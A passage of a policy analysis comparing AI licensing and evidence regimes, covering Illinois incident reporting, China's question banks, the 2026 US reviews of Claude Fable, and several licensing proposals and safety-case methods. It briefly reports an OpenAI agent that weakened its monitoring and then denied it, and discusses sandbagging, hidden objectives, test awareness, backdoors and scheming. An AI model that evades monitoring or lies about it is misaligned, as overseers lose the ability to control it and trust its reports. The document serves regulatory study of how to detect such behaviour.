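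Auditors may be able to go further because the rules they check include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that its model had no hidden objective, an auditor could reasonably ask for the evidence. The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake based on a weak probe might not count as a violation.

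The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act doesn't mention weights or activations. A developer could argue, often correctly, that checking compliance with a framework requires access to its records rather than its model. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking.

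The developer sends state officials a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Officials might therefore learn that the auditor found a serious deviation without learning what it was. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that.

Incident reports could be more revealing than audits. In Illinois, developers must report within 72 hours if a model uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour of the OpenAI agent that weakened its monitoring and then denied it might have met this definition, depending on how one assessed the risk. Such a report is behavioural evidence from real use, so it avoids the problem that the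 model may have recognised a test.

The Illinois law also has a requirement that resembles a licence. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must include the developer's names, addresses and, if it is privately held, its main owners. A developer meets the requirement by filing the statement and paying a fee, so this is registration rather than approval based on evidence of safety.

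### China's question banks

China has the clearest example of approval based on a published test. Its binding 2023 rules require a safety assessment and a government filing for public AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard that supports this process, took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

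An assessor tests the model with questions from three banks. The minimum sizes come from an appendix of reference methods, though the 90% requirement in the first row is also in the main text.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
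| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. It includes questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a model has to give acceptable answers to many questions on sensitive subjects. A frontier licensing test could use the same idea, because an authority that measured only refusals of dangerous requests would encourage developers to make models that also refused ordinary questions about chemistry or computer security.

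Sampling error is a minor problem. If a model fails 10% of the questions in the bank, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give a failure rate within two percentage points of that. The more serious problem is that the pass mark applies to the average, so a model can pass while failing every question on one risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on a risk such as inciting separatism, which is 2.5% of the smallest bank, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 25. A model that failed all 25 and answered the rest correctly would score 97.5%.

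The refusal test might not catch this model either. Of the 500 questions, 20 cover that risk, so a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. The test allows a model to answer up to 15 questions it should have refused, so this one would probably pass. An average is acceptable when the harms are about equally serious, but a licensing authority would want a separate pass mark for help with biological weapons, and would be unlikely to set it as low as 90%.

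Developers may also train on the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the final sample comes from the same bank, a pass may show only that the model has learned those questions. The reference methods call for updating the questions at least once a month, which helps if the new ones are substantially different.

The standard is more precise about design evidence than the EU's Code. A developer must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and 96% must be clean. Keyword searches or classifiers check at least 10% of all the data, and 98% of what they check must pass. These thresholds are easy to audit, but the 2% allowed to fail would be 300 billion tokens in a training set the size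 of Llama 3.1's. The developer must therefore also rely on its tests of the finished model.

The standard doesn't directly address hidden objectives. Its closest requirement is that developers regularly inspect models for backdoors, which are triggers that make a model behave differently. The assessor reviews the developer's plans for finding and removing backdoors, and its records of having done so. This evidence shows that the developer searched, but not that the search would have found a backdoor, and no pass mark requires the developer to try its method on a model with a known one.

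The editors of the English translation question how far officials can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Even if perfectly enforced, the assessment would miss much of what worries people about frontier models, because its 31 risks concern the content of training data and answers. A model could pass and still be able to break into a hardened network. The assessment also covers only services offered to the public, so a developer could use a more dangerous model internally without having it assessed.

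### The federal reviews of 2026

The United States, by contrast, looked first at hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register, instructed agencies to develop classified benchmarks for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use them to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

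Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. The order sets out how to decide which models deserve attention, but it sets no standard for when one is safe enough to release. It didn't need one, because it expressly does not authorise licensing.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power and sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for every customer, saying it had no other way to comply.

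Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The concern was reportedly a jailbreak of Fable that another private company had told the government about. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic claimed that officials had tested the model beforehand and assured the company that it was safe. The government then justified the directive with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation.

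A jailbreak is good evidence that a safeguard can fail, but by late 2025 AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. If one jailbreak were enough to take a model offline, no model could stay on the market. To judge whether Fable was unusually dangerous, an authority would have needed to know how much skill the jailbreak took, what it let people do, and whether they could have got the same help from another model. The government may have had this information, but it published none of it.

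Fable was offline for nineteen days. After private talks between Anthropic and the White House, it came back with new safeguards that limited what it could do and passed more requests to weaker models. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of companies for two weeks. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access to frontier models by August, and that the government had not explained how it chose them.

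The executive order's review framework was due at the start of August. The White House said it would keep the framework secret, and reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments.

### A licence without a stated standard

Critics objected that the government had created a licensing system without saying what applicants had to prove. In June, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements, and that officials would therefore refuse every request for a general release. Its author had worked on AI policy in the White House and has since joined OpenAI, which had a model under review, though the article disclaims any connection with the company's views.

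The prediction was too pessimistic. The government let Fable return within weeks, and both companies have since released more capable models. The complaint about the missing standard is stronger. In June the government came close to holding both powers in Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation. It could put heavy pressure on developers to accept tests, and it showed that it could in effect take a model off the market. But it had no rule connecting the two, so nobody could tell which test result would lead to which decision.

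An unpublished standard affects the quality of the evidence as well as the fairness of the process. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't tell whether to work next on stronger safeguards, deeper elicitation or an analysis of the model's internals. It also has a reason not to look for problems that officials might not notice themselves. If its researchers found unspoken test awareness in half of a model's safety audits, reporting it voluntarily would be risky, because without a published standard they couldn't find out what it meant for the release.

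The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the informal system worse in some ways, because a formal one would come with public reasons and a right of appeal. De Mooy, who accepts the case for security reviews before release, proposes a fixed list of outcomes, from permission to a limited delay for more evidence, each with written reasons. If the time limit expired, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. That rule protects developers from endless delay, but a model could be released because the reviewers were slow. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a licence would put it on the developer.

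Hyperdimensional raises a different difficulty: some evidence exists only after release. Anthropic could have learned more from millions of real users than from any laboratory test about where Fable's safeguards were too strict or too weak. This is a persuasive argument for using a release to study refusals that annoy customers, but a poor one for using it to find out whether a safeguard stops a catastrophic attack. An authority could allow a limited release to collect evidence about such refusals, as it did with GPT-5.6, but it would need to say beforehand what it hoped to learn.

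The government has good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A detailed hacking benchmark could show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about, and a test of help with biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the questions.

These reasons apply much more to the questions than to the pass mark. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI authority could similarly announce that it will restrict any model able to take over a hardened company network without human help, but keep the network's design secret. The comparison is imperfect because a company can measure key length exactly, while a model's result on such a test depends on the network, the token budget and the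 testers' skill.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. AISI disclosed that it had misconfigured Zero Energy and given the models a head start, so readers could allow for this when interpreting the results. If a classified test had the same flaw, a developer might lose months of sales without learning why. Independent experts with security clearance could review the tests, and the government could tell a developer the type of failure without revealing the questions.

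## What proposed licensing regimes would require

A licensing law could specify in advance what a developer has to show, which the federal reviews of 2026 did not do. Campaign groups, members of Congress and AI companies have proposed several such laws, along with weaker rules that would require a test but no permission. Most of the proposals specify who would examine a model, and some specify what the examiner could see, but they are much vaguer about which results would be good enough. None of the provisions compared here mentions interpretability.

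### Predictions and plans before training

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill for Congress. thezvi's *RTFB* goes through it clause by clause. The bill would have created a federal agency and required separate permits for the hardware, training, weights and deployment of any AI system near the frontier or with a capability that could pose major security risks.

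For a training permit, the agency would have scored how well the developer had specified the greatest capabilities it intended the model to have and explained why they would be safe. It would also have scored the extent to which the developer had "a theory predicting" how those capabilities would develop. The developer would also have needed a plan for any departure from its predictions, which could mean halting training and telling the government.

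This makes good use of the little evidence available before a model exists. Some abilities are hard to predict, but a wrong forecast would give the agency a reason to step in before training ended. The bill also gave credit for a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", which presumably means a record of past forecasts. Such a record would be better evidence than the theory itself, though a new company would not have one.

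Below this tier, a developer using at least 10²⁴ operations would have needed no permit. It would have had to register its training plan, test the model every month, and stop training if the model scored 80% on any listed benchmark. The stopping rule relies on behavioural evidence alone, so a sandbagging model might never have triggered it.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposes a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's. Applicants would submit detailed risk-reduction plans that match the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The plans would include procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. Such plans are weaker design evidence than a forecast. An authority could check that the shutdown procedure exists, and even rehearse it, but the plans contain no prediction about the model that training could disprove.

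Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* also proposes requiring one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. Salvador says one of the scheme's main difficulties is determining what makes a model ready for deployment.

### Alignment as one score among several

Under CAIP's 2024 bill, the agency reviewing an application for a deployment permit would have scored the evidence that the system was "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions. This comes close to asking the applicant to show that the model has no hidden objective, which the other proposals mostly don't ask for so directly. The bill did not specify what would count as evidence of robust alignment, so a developer could have submitted behavioural tests, probe results or training records, and the agency would have decided how many points each deserved.

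Alignment was only one of seven factors. The others included how well the developer could trace the system's use, how it would monitor the system and shut it down, and whether the system could spread by itself or help someone make a biological weapon. thezvi approves of most of the factors but objects to adding them up, because an agency might then grant a permit just because the application satisfied enough of them.

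Suppose each of the seven factors is worth up to ten points and the pass mark is 50 out of 70. A developer that scores nine on six factors and zero on alignment has 54 points and gets its permit. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum for each factor, but the bill as thezvi describes it didn't specify minimums.

Thezvi also worries that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would decide its application, particularly because the agency would have scored the applicant's reputation too. That could help favoured companies and shut out newcomers. But thezvi concedes that a determined developer could probably game any fixed list of technical requirements, so somebody has to judge whether the developer is following the spirit of the rules. The problem seems especially hard for alignment, because a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to pass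 it.

The second version of the bill, which the Center for AI Policy (2025) called the Responsible AI Act, would leave much of the assessment to independent auditors. A developer that spent at least $1 billion training a general-purpose system would need auditors to certify that its safeguards were adequate to prevent catastrophic outcomes. A new federal office would review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

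A developer also doesn't have to show that its model is aligned if it can show that its safeguards would contain a misaligned one. Auditors can test safeguards by attacking them, but nobody yet has a reliable test for alignment.

### Thirty days of tests

OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have proposed schemes based on testing models shortly before release. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models but would not let it block them. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk would remain if the system were deployed as planned. It would recommend improvements, and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

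Under the blueprint, organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess things that a test before release would miss, namely how developers use powerful models internally, how they monitor those models, and how well they protect the weights. They would also track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Some of this would be design evidence, since it concerns developers' processes more than the outputs of any one model.

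The Institute for Security and Technology objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the measurements later, with help from the companies it would be measuring. The institute considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. It accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants the methods published and independently validated, and wants CAISI, as the public body, to make the final decision on them alone.

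Hassabis published a rival plan about a month after the government took Anthropic's Fable model offline. It would create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. According to the news site TechCentral, AI companies would fund the body, and most of its board members would be independent experts. The body would test models for cyber, biological and "deception" or agentic risks. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

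That condition is sensible, but it will be much harder to meet for a deception test than for a hacking test. Evaluators can check a hacking test against what the same model does to other networks, but they can check a deception test mainly on models that researchers have trained to deceive. The body might therefore be able to make its hacking tests compulsory years before it has a deception test good enough to require.

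Thirty days is probably long enough to measure hacking ability, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took under two days. But thirty days may be too short to find a hidden flaw. The examiners in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game had 240 person-hours, or three weeks' work for two people, and still misjudged three of the five models.

Congress had considered a stricter version of government testing before either plan appeared. A now-defunct Senate bill from December 2024 would have created an office to evaluate models for national security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

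### What outside evaluators could examine

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to test their own models and have an outside evaluator review the results. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also publish a system card with each significantly more capable model and a report on their overall risks at least every six months.

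The evaluator would get unredacted versions of these documents, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish its own view of the risk, including any disagreement with the developer. It could not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture or size, but otherwise the developer could do little to restrict what the evaluator published.

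"Access to the models" could mean anything from a chat window to the weights. The framework mentions versions with fewer safeguards only to require outsiders who receive them to keep them secure. It gives evaluators no right to activations, unedited reasoning or fine-tuning, all of which Apollo Research wants as a minimum. An evaluator could ask whether the developer had found signs of unspoken test awareness and would be entitled to a reasonable answer, but could not necessarily check it.

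It would also be a violation if the evaluator had too little time or access for a "high-integrity evaluation", and the government could act on it. An evaluator could argue that it cannot assess the risk of losing control of a model without examining the model's internals. If the government agreed, the framework would in effect require access for interpretability.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, sets out the duties of outside assessors in more detail. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation. These developers are companies that, over three years, have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The government would license the verification organisations but not the models.

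To get a licence, a verifier would submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposed to use, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would have to find every element of this plan adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on the decision. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a form of interpretability.

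This arrangement lets the methods improve without a new law. A verifier could propose to repeat safety tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic has done. But because every element of the plan has to be adequate, a cautious verifier might leave out an experimental method that could get its application rejected. Another provision would discourage such caution, since a verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

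Developers would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and "systems", as far as reasonably necessary. That wording could cover activations as well as training records. The verifier would report at least every six months on the developer's public products and internal use of models. It would also have to describe any important limit on what it could examine. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce the findings.

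If a model that the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, the verifier would lose its licence unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This threat is important because the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct.

The bill follows the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft also relied on disclosure and licensed verifiers and did not require government approval before deployment. According to the Cato Institute, it would also have paid for government experts to check the auditors' results. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the implied funding at about $100 million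 a year and expects expert staff, rather than computing power, to be in short supply, since running tests takes far less computing power than training a model.

### When the evidence is incomplete

The proposals differ most on what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer decides whether to release it, and may also release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the rule therefore constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. It calls the evaluation, in practice, "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement".

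Anthropic offers legislators a choice of designs. In all of them, an agency could act on four kinds of violation: the developer failed to produce the required reports and evaluations, it hired an unqualified or biased evaluator, it gave the evaluator too little time or access, or its own or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

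One optional limit would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Suppose an evaluator with all the time and access it wants concludes that it can't tell whether a model has a hidden objective. The reports are complete, the evaluator is qualified and nobody has found a significant risk, so the agency has no violation to act on. An authority that placed the burden of proof on the developer would refuse a licence on the same finding. The evaluator could perhaps argue that so much uncertainty is itself a significant risk, but the framework leaves this unresolved.

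The limit protects developers from officials who might use a safety power for political ends. Anthropic soon had reason to want such protection, because the government issued its directive against Fable two days after the framework was published. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's accompanying essay, also calls for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But at one point the essay describes a stricter standard than the framework's, under which the government should block or reverse a release if the model does "not meet high standards of safety". A model whose safety nobody can determine hasn't met a high standard, so it could fail the essay's test and still stay on the market under the framework.

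The FRONTIER Act would also leave most doubtful models in use. After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would have a week to judge whether this was enough. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for withholding access, but the verification section sets no fine for failing to make the model safe enough. The Under Secretary could write rules on when developers must take corrective action.

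A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. If the government had published methods for assessing the risk, the Secretary would have to apply them before making a finding.

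The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI below that level. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, states that the pause would last until a new regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A developer could not end the pause by producing better evidence about its models. The summary mentions no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence.

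The ban also makes evidence about a model's goals irrelevant. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, it covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Both criteria concern what a system can do, so a system that met either one would be illegal even if its developer could prove it had no hidden objective.

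A developer would instead have to show that its model lacked these abilities. Under the summary's wording, it would also have to show that nobody could "easily" modify the model to have them. A chat test couldn't rule this out, so testers would need to fine-tune the model and give it better tools. Even then, the first part of the definition might cause problems, because frontier models already outperform most people at many cognitive tasks and it is unclear what counts as "most domains".

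### The proposals compared

The table leaves out the Great American AI Act, which closely resembles the FRONTIER Act, and the defunct Senate bill.

| Proposal | Claim to be shown | Behavioural evidence | Interpretability evidence | Design evidence | Who decides | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP, 2024 | Capabilities are predictable; the system is robustly aligned | Tests could earn points for alignment | Not named, but could earn points for alignment | Theory of capabilities, training and security plans | New federal agency | Lower score, but perhaps still a permit |
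| CAIP, 2025 | Safeguards are adequate to prevent catastrophe | Testing by independent auditors | Not named | Security of data centres | New federal office, after an audit | No permit |
| ControlAI | Risk plans match the Seoul commitments | Not specified | Not named | Risk and shutdown plans | Licensing authority | No licence to train |
| OpenAI | None that could prevent release | Government tests before release | Not named | Periodic review of security, monitoring and internal use | The developer | Release can go ahead |
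| Anthropic | No assessment has found a significant risk in four areas | Tests by the developer and an outside evaluator | Not named, but an evaluator might argue it needs the access | Unredacted reports, answers to questions | Agency, or a court | Missing reports or access are a violation; an inconclusive result is not |
| Hassabis | The model passes tests for a few dangerous abilities | Tests up to 30 days before release | Not named | Not specified | Industry-funded standards body | Nothing at first; later, no US release |
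| FRONTIER Act | Benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk | Chosen by the verifier, with government approval | Not named, but a verifier could propose it | Records, staff and systems | Verifier assesses; Secretary of Commerce can suspend | Possible fines, but the model stays in use unless the risk is imminent |
| Sanders–Casar | The system is not superintelligent and meets future rules | For the new department to set | For the new department to set | For the new department to set | New Department of AI | No deployment |

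The proposals that would withhold permission come mainly from campaigners and legislators. Among the company proposals, only the later stage of Hassabis's plan would require every frontier model to pass before release. Anthropic's would let the government stop models, but the violations it lists mostly concern assessments of models already in use.

### What the authors would gain

OpenAI's plan would give the company a single federal framework that overrode state laws on frontier safety, and a government test that could not stop its releases. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override the state laws quickly, while CAISI would need years to develop its methods. In the meantime, developers might face neither set of rules. The plan would also stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, which could exclude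 some of OpenAI's competitors.

Anthropic already publishes system cards and risk reports, so its framework would require less new work from it than from a rival that had published little. Other provisions go against its commercial interest. Anthropic opposes letting a federal regime override state laws unless that regime is at least as strict as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes, and it rejects immunity for developers that comply. The framework does not require interpretability, although such a requirement might also have favoured Anthropic, which has published a lot of internal analysis.

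Hassabis's plan would give Google DeepMind and its competitors a predictable procedure in place of sudden government orders. It would also apply to foreign and open-weight models, though it doesn't specify how an American body would compel Chinese developers to take part. Hassabis described being tested as "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". But according to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued that a process limited to the companies solves their problems and lets governments appear to be acting.

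CAIP and ControlAI campaign to reduce catastrophic risk and don't sell models, so they are probably more likely to demand too much evidence than too little. Sanders and Casar announced their bill shortly before the midterm elections, when candidates were competing to show that they took AI seriously. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, apparently against their employers' interests.

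### One standard for a general technology

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, objects that no single body could set one standard of evidence for a technology as general as AI. A company applies to sell a drug for a particular condition, and the trial measures whether it helps patients with that condition. But one AI model might mark homework, manage a hospital's computers and advise a chemist. Evidence that it does one of these tasks safely is little help in judging the others, and officials would have to understand every field in which people might use it.

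This argument is strong against certifying a model as safe in general, but weaker against a licence limited to a few catastrophic risks, which most of these proposals would create. Amodei would let the government block models only over the four risks in Anthropic's framework. OpenAI and Hassabis have similar lists. An authority could then set a separate standard for each risk, without assessing unrelated uses such as homework help. For hacking, it might test whether a model can take over a hardened network, and for biological weapons, how much the model helps amateurs with a harmless version of the work.

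The narrower scope leaves out privacy violations, discrimination and fraud, which affect far more people today. But an authority that licensed models for catastrophic risks would not have to replace the laws on those harms. The FRONTIER Act, for example, overrides state laws on frontier safety but preserves generally applicable laws and state rules on how people use AI.

Amodei also argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have required pointless work and missed the real dangers. The argument is convincing for hacking, where models have passed demanding tests and found real vulnerabilities. It is less convincing for loss of control. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can ignore restrictions, but evaluators still have no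 agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape human control.

Testing for loss of control would also undo some of the narrowing that the shorter list was meant to achieve. A model could act against its developer's wishes in any of its uses, and good behaviour in one use may not carry over to another, as with the model that promoted Bird Labs only to business customers. Even an authority that cared about only one kind of harm would have to decide which situations to test.

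The FRONTIER Act's standard for acceptable risk would require a verifier to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The Act defines catastrophes fairly well, as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It does not limit the benefits in the same way, so the verifier would have to estimate what the model is worth to everyone who might use it.

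Suppose a verifier weighs a model's expected benefits of $20 billion against the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The model is acceptable if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%, because 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion. One careful verifier might estimate the chance at 1% and another at 4%, and existing tests could hardly show which was right. If the expected benefits were $100 billion, the limit would rise to 10%, and a developer could meet the standard with a model that had a 9% chance of causing the catastrophe. The Under Secretary could try to prevent this with stricter minimum requirements, but would first have to decide how much risk is too much regardless of the benefits.

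## Rules for combining the kinds of evidence

Most of the proposed laws list the evidence a developer must submit, but not how an authority should weigh one piece against another. In an invented example, a developer applies to release a general-purpose chat model and claims that it reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons. The model passed the authority's tests by refusing 99% of such requests. A linear probe on its activations separates these requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.97, and the probe works better on the model after safety training than before. Disabling the internal components that seem to produce the refusals lowers the refusal rate by 1.1 standard deviations. The developer has no plan for monitoring the model after release.

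The authority could ask the developer to argue that the combined evidence shows the model is safe, set separate evidence requirements for each type of claim, or license the model only for particular uses with certain safeguards. The licensing decision depends on which of these approaches the authority chooses.

### Making the developer argue

The developer's argument would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides into four parts. The objective states what counts as safe enough, for example a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope specifies the version of the model, its safeguards and who may use it. The evidence includes test results, expert judgements and records, and the argument explains why this evidence shows the model meets the objective. A reviewer assumes the system is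 unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Some regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways must approve a safety case before they grant a licence.

A safety case makes gaps easier to see than a list of results does. In the invented application, for example, the evidence concerns direct requests for help. To conclude that the release is safe, the developer would also have to argue that users can't get the same help by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts.

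The simplest safety argument is an inability argument, which holds that the model can't do the harm. Buhl and colleagues expect this argument to fail once models cross dangerous capability thresholds, as some now have in hacking. A developer can then argue that control measures would stop the model. But *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, a 2025 safety case framework, predicts that control arguments will eventually fail too. These arguments depend on human testers devising attacks at least as good as the model's own, which is hard to justify once the model rivals human experts. The developer would then have to argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it could do harm but won't. Behavioural tests are weakest as evidence of trustworthiness, and Buhl and colleagues think developers may need an understanding of the model's internals that they don't yet have.

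Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both the stealth of the best humans and a basic awareness of its situation, and the model lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, found that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported claims about the tasks it had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use.

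The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update passed ordinary checks and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, but a saboteur whose change looked like an ordinary mistake might get past the same checks. A table of test scores would not have revealed this premise, and no test of Gemini could have fixed it.

The review took about four person-months, so fitting it into a thirty-day assessment would take four people working full time. To weigh each result, the reviewers asked whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words, such as "weak confirmation", because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count separately.

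Companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims, among other things, that the model was unable to undermine the assessment of its own alignment. Anthropic said when it piloted such reports that it avoided the term "safety case" because it was not claiming to have reached a predetermined level of risk. A licensing authority would need that stronger claim, and reviewers don't always accept even the weaker claims companies do make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and questions of a survey it cited.

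Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for frontier AI usually start too late and should cover decisions throughout development, as they do for aircraft. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used only to rubber-stamp a decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, add that AI can now write a coherent case that nobody at the company understands. They would require the decision-maker to show that they can explain the argument, make predictions from it and revise it, but have not yet tested these checks.

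A reviewer would probably send the invented application back because the developer has no plan to keep its safety case up to date. Buhl and colleagues treat a safety case as a document that the developer keeps updating, for instance by tracking how often refusals hold after release. The developer could respond by limiting the release to a few trusted customers and arguing that such a release needs no monitoring, and another reviewer might agree.

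### What a second line of evidence adds

Engineers often support one claim with two different arguments, or "legs". The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station did this for the software in its protection system, combining evidence about the design process with direct evaluation of the finished system. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work out how much doubt a single leg leaves. Let α be the doubt that remains after a successful test if the test's assumptions are true, and q the probability that they are true. An assessor who cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions fail has a total doubt of at most

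αq + (1 − q)

If a protection system handles 4,603 simulated demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. But if the assessor is only 99% sure that the simulation resembled real use, the doubt doubles from 1% to about 2%. For a frontier model, the doubtful assumption may be that the model didn't recognise the test. An assessor who is 90% sure it didn't has to allow for at least 10% doubt, however many tests the model passes.

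A second leg can reduce that doubt if it depends on different assumptions. Two legs that each give 90% confidence would together give 99% if they were independent, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely in practice. In a plausible example from *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007), a second leg cut the doubt to a third of its earlier level. Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can fully support the claim and still lower overall confidence. With a frontier model, this might happen if a probe's results were so good that the assessor suspected the developer of training the model to produce them.

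### Setting the evidence by the claim

Seth and Sankarapu would leave less to the reviewer's judgement. They want the law to separate bounded claims, such as a limit on a narrow skill, from claims that a hidden property is absent. In their view, behavioural tests can support the first kind, but the second requires internal evidence, which is not yet sufficient.

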